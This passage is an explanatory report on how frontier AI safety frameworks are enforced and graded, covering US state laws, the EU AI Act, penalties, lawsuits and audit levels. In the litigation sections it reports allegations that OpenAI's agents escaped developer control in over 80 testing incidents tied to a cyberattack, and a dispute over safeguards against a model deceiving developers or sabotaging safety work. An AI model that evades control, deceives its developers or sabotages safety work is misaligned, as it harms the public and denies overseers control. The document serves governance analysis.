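Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. According to McDermott, the state's attorney general also receives the redacted version. To see the redacted passages, an official would have to demand the full copy, which the company must keep for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

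An auditor at Tarn would probably compare the signature and release dates and see that the signature came eleven days late. Nobody in California has to make that comparison. The auditor would still arrive months after the launch, and the Illinois attorney general would have to decide whether to sue.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under European law, by contrast, the main duty doesn't depend on what the company has written, so Tarn couldn't escape it by deleting a sentence from its framework. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Systemic risks are roughly the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause.

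The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to create a framework, implement it, and send the AI Office any update within five business days of confirming it, with a record of what changed and why. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to comply with the Act by other adequate means.

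Three of the Code's measures deal with internal governance.

**Measure 8.1** covers responsibility. Companies must assign the four jobs that correspond to the three lines and the board. The Code presumes that a company has complied if it meets these conditions, as appropriate to its risks:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees risk management.
- Executives who run activities such as research or product development own the risks those activities create.
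- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work, and must not also run research or product development.
- A head of internal audit or a similar person provides assurance, with outside help where appropriate.

The third condition would exclude an officer who also runs research. In 2024, Anthropic announced that its Chief Science Officer was its RSO. He would fit better as a risk owner, and the company would need someone else to do the monitoring. A company can comply in another way, but it then loses the presumption.

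**Measure 8.2** requires management to oversee whether the people with these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team that has to ask the product team for processors can't run its tests if the product team needs those processors for a launch.

Measure 8.3 covers risk culture, meaning whether staff can take a balanced view of risk and challenge decisions. The Code's examples of good signs include leaders who explain the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns, and reporting channels that people use. Because these are examples, not requirements, a regulator would struggle to prove a breach from one missing survey.

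Measures 8.1 to 8.3 come closer to the three lines model than anything in the American laws, but they don't require anyone to have the power to stop a launch. A company could satisfy all three with a safety executive whose advice the chief executive always rejects, although a regulator might ask whether that executive was really allowed to challenge decisions.

The European Commission enforces the Act through the AI Office, and can demand documents, test a model, and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking a promise in the Code could help the Commission show that a provider infringed the Act, but it isn't automatically an infringement.

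| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under the Code |
| Duty to follow it | Yes | Check the penalty clause | Yes | Under the Code |
| Duty to reduce risk whatever the framework contains | No | No | No | Yes |
| Who can act | Attorney General | Attorney General and a state office | Attorney General | European Commission |
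| Outside compliance audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No general yearly audit; the Commission can test models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Penalties compared with revenue

*The Business Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. This is a press estimate of an annual rate, so it may differ from the revenue in the company's accounts. A rate of $40 billion a year is about $76,000 a minute.

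| Maximum penalty | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|
| $1 million (one violation in California) | 13 minutes |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | 39 minutes |
| $1.2 billion (3% of turnover in the EU) | 11 days |

The Commission calculates the European maximum from turnover in the previous financial year, so if a company's revenue is doubling every year, its maximum fine will be about half of what its current revenue rate suggests. All of these figures are upper limits, and regulators seldom start with the maximum.

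A fine deters a breach only if it is large enough to offset the chance that the company won't be caught. If Tarn gains $50 million by launching early and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to remove the incentive. California would need to find 250 violations to fine Tarn that much. The EU could do it with one fine if Tarn's turnover were above about $8.3 billion.

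Other consequences may cost a company much more. If a new model would bring in a tenth of OpenAI's revenue, a court order blocking its release would cost about $11 million a day. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, so two days of searching cost as much as SB 53's maximum penalty. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules could also drive away customers such as banks and hospitals, which have to justify their suppliers to their own regulators. A grader who reports only the maximum fine will therefore understate the pressure on a company. Reputational damage is an unreliable substitute for a penalty, though, because customers have to learn about the violation and have another supplier they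 can switch to.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public argument over SB 53's duty to follow a framework began about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

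OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. A lawyer at Encode, an AI policy group, didn't think the wording was ambiguous.

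The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan reported a public allegation, so a grader should not record it as a formal complaint or a finding, even though some people call it a complaint under SB 53. The grader should enter "disputed" and show the framework's sentence and OpenAI's later explanation side by side.

SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but this exception doesn't cover the duty to comply. If a court decided that the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it didn't could excuse its public statements but not the missing safeguards. That belief might still reduce the penalty.

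### Whether penalties make frameworks vaguer

The dispute supports the objection that laws like SB 53 give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. OpenAI's main defence was that its wording was unclear, and clearer wording would have weakened that defence. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained that the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, which it can change as needed, and not to violate the plan or lie about it.

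There is little evidence so far that penalties have this effect. xAI changed "would" to "may" in August 2025, the month before California's governor signed SB 53, so it can't have been reacting to an enacted law, though it may have expected one. Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping its pause commitment. The fines are also too small to explain much by themselves. If a company has a 10% chance of breaching a specific promise and the state detects half of all breaches, the promise adds at most $50,000 to the expected fines for a single violation. Lawyers are more likely to worry that someone will quote the promise in a much larger lawsuit.

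California's ten topics don't go far enough to prevent vagueness, though supporters of these laws say minimum content rules can. A company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so Tarn could probably cover deployment decisions with "The Head of Safety will review safeguards as appropriate." A useful rule would require the framework to name who approves each launch, what evidence that person must see, and what happens if they refuse.

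The other reply is to point to audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Audits should catch companies that write good rules and ignore them. But an auditor who checks whether the Head of Safety reviewed the safeguards "as appropriate" will accept a meeting in her calendar as evidence that she did. Audits may even give companies more reason to write vague rules, because they make it more likely that someone will notice a breach of a specific one.

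Content rules and audits therefore depend on each other. Illinois could also ask auditors to list every commitment too vague to test, so that vague wording would be reported publicly instead of helping companies avoid scrutiny. The EU's direct duty to reduce risk is a stronger answer because a vague framework doesn't narrow it, but enforcing it requires officials who can judge for themselves whether a safeguard is good enough.

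### Lawsuits and investigations so far

By mid-November 2026, governments and campaigners had taken several kinds of action against AI developers, mostly without relying on the frontier AI laws.

| 2026 | Who acted | Legal route | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Midas Project | SB 53 | Public allegation |
| June | Florida | Consumer protection, negligence, nuisance and others | Lawsuit |
| August | Fifteen attorneys general | Consumer protection and data privacy | Letter |
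| September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Industry-wide inquiry | Investigation, confirmed by an official |
| November | Four nonprofits | Unfair competition | Lawsuit |
| November | California | Unfair competition and nuisance | Lawsuit |

The August letter shows what officials can do in states without a frontier AI law. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 others told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy statutes in the Hugging Face attack. They asked it to preserve all its policies on safe testing and any internal complaints about safeguards, and to stop certain cyber evaluations until it could show they were safe to run. The letter can't compel OpenAI to stop the evaluations, but the request to preserve documents has more force because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence relevant to a lawsuit it expects.

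California's lawsuit is the most important case for graders. Filed on 16 November, it was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. Its title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes but not SB 53, even though the Attorney General is the only person who can seek that law's penalties. Graders can check whether the rest of the complaint relies on SB 53 by searching for "22757", which begins the law's section numbers.

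A prosecutor has good reasons to prefer the older statutes. SB 53's frameworks concern catastrophic risks, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under the unfair competition law, the state must show an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, but it doesn't have to argue that hacking Hugging Face came close to a catastrophe. The available remedies are also broader. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants.

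That last figure looks small, but the total penalty depends on how violations are counted. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. Counting one violation per incident would bring the penalty to about $400,000, while counting one for each of a million misled users would bring it to $2.5 billion per defendant. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, by counting individual misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

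The case also shows the difference between having a right to demand evidence and having the evidence. The state served a subpoena on 30 September and complains that OpenAI has answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson pointed to the reports the company has published and argued that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. No court has ruled on any of this, so a grader should record the state's claims as allegations.

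A suit by four nonprofits may settle whether private plaintiffs can enforce California's AI law, SB 53. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a San Francisco court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their AI laws. Wilson Sonsini points out that SB 53 has no such express bar, although only the Attorney General can collect its civil penalties. California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue over practices that break other laws if they have lost money or property themselves. A court might therefore grant a private plaintiff an order based on a company's breach of its framework, but none has yet done so under SB 53.

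### Consumer-protection and securities law

Consumer-protection law punishes deception, and a company that intended to keep a commitment but later failed hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. Tarn's position would get worse each day it left "We will not deploy until the Head of Safety has approved the safeguards" on its website after Thursday, because it would then know that the sentence misled customers.

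This route is also available across the US, since every state has such a law. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and has sued Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on the public, not who approved a model, so a grader can learn little about governance from it. Executives may still take a sign-off procedure more seriously if they could be sued personally.

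Securities law protects investors, and it will matter more as AI developers sell shares to the public. Investors who buy in a public offering can sue over a materially false registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic's prospectus described a safety approval that executives routinely skipped, and the share price fell when this came out, shareholders would have grounds to sue. The US Securities and Exchange Commission could also act. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the commission's charges that, after a fatal 737 MAX crash, it had misled investors about the plane's safety.

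Both routes again favor companies that make vague commitments. American courts usually hold that no reasonable investor would rely on a statement like "we are committed to safety," whereas "no model ships without written approval" is a factual claim that someone can disprove. Investors can also recover only their own losses, so they have no claim if a reckless launch raises the share price.

OpenAI faces one further kind of outside enforcement, through the undertakings it gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured.

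### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 fails most of the six tests. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary statement of principles. The accord creates no offence, gives no regulator the power to demand evidence, and carries no fine. A company that dropped its outside assessor would face no liability under the accord itself.

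The accord could acquire some legal force indirectly. If a signatory tells customers or investors that an independent board committee checks its safety controls, but the committee never meets, the statement may be deceptive under the laws above. The accord would be useful to a prosecutor mainly as a list of things the company publicly claimed to do.

A signatory can let outsiders hold it to the accord by copying those commitments into the framework it publishes under SB 53. California's Attorney General could then sue if the company ignored them, at least until it amended the framework. Graders can search each signatory's California framework for the outside assessor and the board committee, and should give the accord no credit for enforceability if neither appears.

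## Grading when public documents are silent or vague

Most graders have only what a developer chooses to publish, which often doesn't answer their questions about governance. Suppose a developer's framework never mentions its board. The board may have no role in launches, or it may have a committee that reviews every one. A grader who has only the framework would give the developer the same score either way.

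### Where the errors come from

SaferAI scores a criterion at 0% when the company doesn't mention it. That accurately records what the text contains, but a reader who sees "board risk committee: 0%" will probably conclude that the company has no such committee, when it may have one it hasn't disclosed.

Google DeepMind's framework shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company lacks a governance body or just hasn't disclosed it. Version 2.0 named three bodies: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score on whether it has an advisory committee. Google may have abolished the councils, merged them, or kept them unchanged and stopped naming them.

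The Future of Life Institute has the same difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. Graders may also leave out a practice that every company hides, so no company loses marks for it. The institute, for example, doesn't grade companies' spending on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

Companies can also describe a process that is bad or that nobody follows. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that promises outside audits, earns a good score, and then hires auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems. They concede that public grading may encourage companies to make strong promises for the sake of their reputation.

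Sometimes a governance power missing from a company's safety framework appears in another document. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release under the undertakings OpenAI gave two attorneys general, and a grader who read only the Preparedness Framework would miss this. SaferAI gives OpenAI 0% for oversight from outside the board, although the committee has belonged to the nonprofit that controls the company since the restructuring. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead of its Frontier Compliance Framework because the policy was more comprehensive, so any governance rule that appeared only in the Frontier Compliance Framework received no credit.

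Graders can also interpret the same words differently. On SaferAI's scale, 25% means "partially addressed" and 50% means "moderately addressed", and Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary isn't always sharp. They gave NVIDIA 50% for a central risk function, though NVIDIA doesn't specify what its risk teams do. A stricter grader could defend 25%, which would lower NVIDIA's governance score by less than one percentage point. The same 25-point difference on external audit, which has three times the weight, would change the score by 2.5 points.

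Reviewers can disagree even about an empty record. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found little to evaluate in governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies.

Blocking power is especially hard to see because it may leave no public trace when it works. Suppose Tarn's Head of Safety reviews ten models in a year, refuses two, and approves eight, while a rival's safety officer, who has never refused a model, approves eight out of eight. The public sees eight properly approved launches at each company. An officer whom engineers take seriously may not need to refuse a model, because they will fix safety problems before bringing it to her. A grader who counts known refusals would give her no credit, but would give credit to an officer who publicly refused a model and was overruled.

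### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

The choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. In SaferAI's overall scores, Meta is just ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of how companies work to prevent catastrophic risks, puts Google DeepMind far ahead. Stelling and colleagues report both sets of scores.

| Company | SaferAI, framework only | AI Lab Watch, wider evidence |
|---|---|---|
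| Meta | 21% | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |

SaferAI credits explicit commitments. Meta scored 41% for risk modelling against Google DeepMind's 13%, because Meta published threat scenarios and described how it develops them. Meta also made more detailed promises about monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues point out that other assessments also count things like safety research and model cards.

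The two rankings are compatible, because a company can write clear commitments and do little safety research, or do excellent research and write a vague framework. They would contradict each other only if they measured the same thing from the same documents on the same date. The percentages also use different scales, so Google DeepMind's 20% in both columns is a coincidence. SaferAI's ranking is the better starting point for finding out what Meta has promised, and AI Lab Watch's is better for finding out which company does more about safety.

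SaferAI tried the wider approach in its 2024 ratings, which covered all public documents. It gave this up partly because a research paper may describe something a company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended tests for unknown dangers, but a reader of its later framework couldn't tell whether it still ran them.

The Future of Life Institute also scored Google DeepMind higher than Meta in July 2026, with 2.01 points to 1.32. This gives AI Lab Watch less support than an independent score would, because the institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in one of its six domains. In the domain that covers safety frameworks, the gap is smaller, with a C for Google DeepMind and a C- for Meta, as one would expect if most of Google DeepMind's lead came from evidence outside its framework.

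SaferAI's ranking is also sensitive to individual scores. Averaging the four dimension scores gives Meta 21.25% and Google DeepMind 20.5%, a gap of 0.75 points. If Google DeepMind had scored 50% instead of 0% for a board risk committee, its overall score would have risen by 1.25 points and it would have ranked above Meta.

### Turning a zero into a range

A grader can report a range to show how much of a score depends on what public documents leave out. SaferAI gives board-level oversight 20% of the governance score, and half of that depends on whether the board has a committee that oversees decisions involving risk, so the committee is worth 10% of the governance score. Google DeepMind got 0% for the committee, and its other criteria add up to about 11.5%, which rounds to the published 12%.

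| What an unpublished document might reveal | Score for the committee | Google DeepMind's governance score |
|---|---|---|
| No committee | 0% | 12% |
| A general committee that sometimes discusses AI | 25% | 14% |
| A committee as well described as OpenAI's | 90% | 21% |
| A perfect committee | 100% | 22% |

So the grader can write "12%, or up to 22% if the board has a committee it hasn't described". At 22%, Google DeepMind would rise from tenth to sixth of the twelve companies if no other score changed. But Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA also got 0% for the committee, and the grader would have to make the same allowance for them.

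The grader can often narrow the range with little effort. For Google DeepMind, the charter of Alphabet's audit committee should show whether the committee has any role in AI launches. A committee that receives a general report on risks across the group would belong in the second row.

The same method works for a whole framework. Google DeepMind scored zero on eight of the 20 governance criteria, and those eight carry about 42% of the weight. The table uses the scores and weights that Stelling and colleagues published. The last column shows what each company would score if it had a perfect but undisclosed practice for every criterion on which it scored zero.

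| Company | Criteria at 0% | Published governance score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 49% | 58% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 35% | 68% |
| xAI | 8 | 16% | 59% |
| Meta | 7 | 15% | 58% |
| Google DeepMind | 8 | 12% | 54% |

The top of the range is an upper limit rather than an estimate, because no company is likely to be hiding eight perfect practices. It is also a bad basis for ranking. OpenAI's limit is higher than Anthropic's only because Anthropic wrote at least a little about more of the criteria, and the calculation treats a 10% grade based on published text as certain. The ranges do show that the three-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind is far too small to indicate a difference in how the two companies are run.

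New evidence should narrow a range from both ends. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 0% for freedom to speak up, but the company described a whistleblowing policy in its answers to the Future of Life Institute. If a grader accepts those answers and gives the company 50% on that item, the range of 12% to 54% becomes 13% to 52%.

These ranges allow only for documents that the grader hasn't seen. They can't allow for misconduct like Tarn's early launch, which would lower a score.

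### Zero or "cannot be assessed"

The best argument for scoring silence as zero is that it rewards disclosure. Suppose five companies have practices that deserve 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, and graders give any silent company the average for the silent group. If all five stay silent, each gets 50. The best company can get 100 by publishing, so it does. The average for the other four falls to 37.5, so the company with 75 publishes too. This continues until only the worst company is silent, because it has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and it means that silence can be good evidence that a company's practice is poor.

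Scoring silence as zero is accurate only if companies lose little by disclosing. A company that publishes a precise rule may expose itself to lawsuits or reveal something useful to a rival. Suppose five companies deserve scores of 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0, and publishing is as bad for each as losing 30 points. The companies with 100 and 75 still publish. The one with 50 would be left with 20, so it does better by staying silent with the two worst and being judged by the group's average of 25. A grader who gives all three zero is therefore too harsh on average.

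Yet scoring it as zero would do some good. The company with 50 points would then be choosing between 20 and zero, so it would publish. The grader would gain one more disclosure but would be slightly unfair to the company with 25. Stelling and colleagues accept a similar tradeoff. They acknowledge that detailed commitments can create legal liability, but reply that frameworks exist to make companies accountable.

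The argument for grading silence as "cannot be assessed" is that readers may take a zero as evidence that a safeguard doesn't exist. A journalist may write that Google DeepMind has no board oversight of AI risk when graders have shown only that it didn't mention any. Zeros also lower the grade of a company that puts its rules in a charter or a contract, where they may bind it more tightly than a framework would.

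Leaving criteria marked "cannot be assessed" out of the average is a serious mistake. Dropping Google DeepMind's eight zeros would raise its governance score from 12% to 20%. The company could then raise its score further by deleting weak passages from its framework. If it kept only the passages on the three criteria where it scored 50%, its score would be 50%, higher than Anthropic's.

The right label depends on what the grader is measuring. For enforceability, zero is usually correct once the grader has checked the other binding documents, because nobody can enforce a rule the company never wrote. For conduct, the grader should enter "cannot be assessed" and keep the criterion in the total as a range of possible scores. A grader who publishes both can write "0% in the framework; practice unknown".

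### A procedure for grading

A grader can prevent many of these errors by settling the method before reading anything.

1. **Fix the documents and the date.** List every document that counts, with its version, and say which ones don't. A sensible list includes the framework, any separate legal compliance framework, published whistleblowing policies, board committee charters and binding undertakings to regulators. Look for the same kinds of document for every company. If a company publishes a new version during the work, either ignore it for now or rescore everyone affected.

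2. **Quote the text for every score.** For a zero, record the search terms and the documents searched, so that a reader who knows of a missed passage can point to it. If the power comes from a charter or an undertaking, name that document beside the score instead of crediting the framework.

3. **Use two graders who work separately.** They should finish before either sees the other's scores. SaferAI's reviewers discussed scores until disagreements were minimal, which probably made the scores better. It also means that readers can't see which ones were hard to agree on, so it is worth keeping the first set.

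4. **Report the disagreement.** Simple agreement can flatter the graders when most answers are "no". Suppose two graders each answer "no" to 14 of 20 questions and agree on 16 of the 20. That is 80% agreement, but they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, if they had scattered their answers at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Agreement this modest is a reason to publish the contested questions by name.

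5. **Grade the text and the track record separately.** The record needs three possible entries for each commitment: kept, broken, or no evidence. "No evidence" will be by far the commonest, and the grader shouldn't turn it into "kept".

Step 5 matters most for companies with good documents. For Tarn's approval rule, the two entries would be "yes, launch requires written approval" and "broken once, by eleven days". A reader who saw only an average of the two would not learn that the rule exists or that the chief executive broke it.

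Letter grades should appear with their numerical scores, because the same score can be reported as different letters. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI an overall score of 2.28, which it reported as a C in its results table and a C+ in the accompanying text.

### Evidence beyond the published text

When a framework doesn't make clear who can stop a launch, the grader has to look for evidence elsewhere. This table ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, though a very good example of one kind can be stronger than a poor example of the next.

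| Evidence | What it can help establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company's answer to a survey | Whether it claims to have an unpublished policy | Nobody has checked the answer |
| Press report or account from former staff | How one dispute went | Often one side of the story |
| Charter, bylaws or securities filing | Who formally holds a power | Doesn't show whether anyone has used it |
| Dated records released in a lawsuit or inquiry | What happened on a particular day | Lawyers chose which records to use |
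| Outside review of one model | Whether the company's account of that model holds up | Covers little of the company |
| Audit with access to minutes and staff | Whether people follow the rules | Expensive, and the public may see only a summary |

Surveys take little effort and can reveal unpublished policies. The Future of Life Institute sent nine companies 35 questions in April 2026. Sixteen were about whistleblowing, so the answers are probably more useful on reporting channels than on who can refuse a launch. The newest questions cover each outside evaluator's financial and governance ties to the company, so readers can discount a favourable review from an evaluator who depends on the company for income.

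Companies can also decline to answer. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not reply. A company that stops answering deserves a little more suspicion than one that never answered, though a reorganisation or an overworked policy team could explain the change just as well.

An answer is more believable when it makes the company look bad. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use. It indicated that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which it had little reason to invent. A claim that OpenAI's safety staff were fully independent would deserve much less weight.

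Survey questions should ask for facts that somebody could later check. Every company can answer yes to "Can your board stop a deployment?", since any board can. A better question is "On what date did a board committee last delay a release that management wanted, and which document records the decision?" The company may refuse to answer, but if it gives a false date, leaked minutes can show that the date is false.

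### AI Assurance Levels

An audit is more useful when readers know how deeply the auditor looked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe that depth. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

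| Level | Duration | Evidence about governance | What it would probably find at Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews about reporting lines | The approval rule, but not the breach |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Release checklists, escalation logs, decision records, interviews in several departments | The eleven-day gap, if the auditor examines that launch |
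| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any process or decision, internal safety messages, major decisions as they happen | The missing signature, on Thursday |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, short-notice inspections | A forged or backdated signature |

For governance, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word. If Tarn's chief executive tells her that the Head of Safety approves every launch, she can check that the written policy matches but will seldom learn about exceptions. At AAL-2 she relies mainly on evidence she gathered herself and asks staff how decisions are really made. She could learn about the two models that the Head of Safety refused to approve, which no public document would reveal.

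AAL-2 still depends on sampling. If one of Tarn's 12 releases in a year broke the rule and the auditor examines three at random, she has a 25% chance of including it. She can improve her odds by choosing the releases herself, starting with those that had the tightest deadlines. She also has to assume that Tarn isn't deliberately deceiving her, an assumption that auditors begin to drop at AAL-3.

Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might be ready for AAL-2 by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon. They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call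 these figures very uncertain. The largest developers can easily afford this, so their reluctance is more likely about secrecy and control.

There are few examples so far. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models among the first AAL-1 audits. Such reviews test a company's argument about its models, not whether the Responsible Scaling Officer could have refused a launch. Anthropic's promised procedural review and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are more relevant to that question, but a grader should still find out what records the reviewers could see before assigning an AAL to either.

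An audit can also reach a conclusion that is correct for what it examined but wrong for the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might confirm that Tarn followed every rule for its flagship chatbot while engineers were using a more dangerous model internally without anyone's approval. The report can also go out of date, for instance when a new chief executive arrives or a board seat falls empty. A grader should therefore copy the audit's scope and date next to its conclusion.

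The auditor's independence needs checking too. The audited company usually pays, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require the money to come from another source at AAL-3, and would impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models or companies, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, so they may be inclined to favour more audits. Their argument that outsiders need access to private records is still sound, because nobody has found another way to check what happened in a private meeting.

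### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside a company, unlike an annual auditor, could see a launch decision in time to object.

The value of an embedded evaluator depends on the terms of the arrangement. An evaluator can work in a developer's office without ever seeing the minutes of a launch meeting. The arrangement could resemble AAL-3 in duration, but if the evaluator saw only test results, it would reveal less about governance than an ordinary AAL-2 audit. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they are checking may also become less impartial if they grow fond of them or hope for a job there.

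The right to publish is the term most likely to cause trouble. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies and gave all of them 0% on this point, because none had promised in its framework to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. If the company can edit the report or delay it until after the launch, an embedded evaluator may know who overruled the safety officer but be unable to tell anyone.

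A grader should enter these pledges as "promised" and change the entry to "kept" only when a named evaluator confirms that the work has begun and publishes the terms. The terms should establish:

- who chose the evaluator, who pays, and who can end the arrangement
- whether the evaluator sees launch decisions before they take effect
- whether she can read board and committee minutes and interview staff without a manager present
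- whether she can publish without the company's consent, and whom she can alert if she thinks a launch is dangerous

Even on the best of these terms, an embedded evaluator has no blocking power unless the company gives it to her. At Tarn, she would have seen on Thursday that the signature was missing and could have told the board that afternoon, but it would still have been up to the directors to stop the launch.
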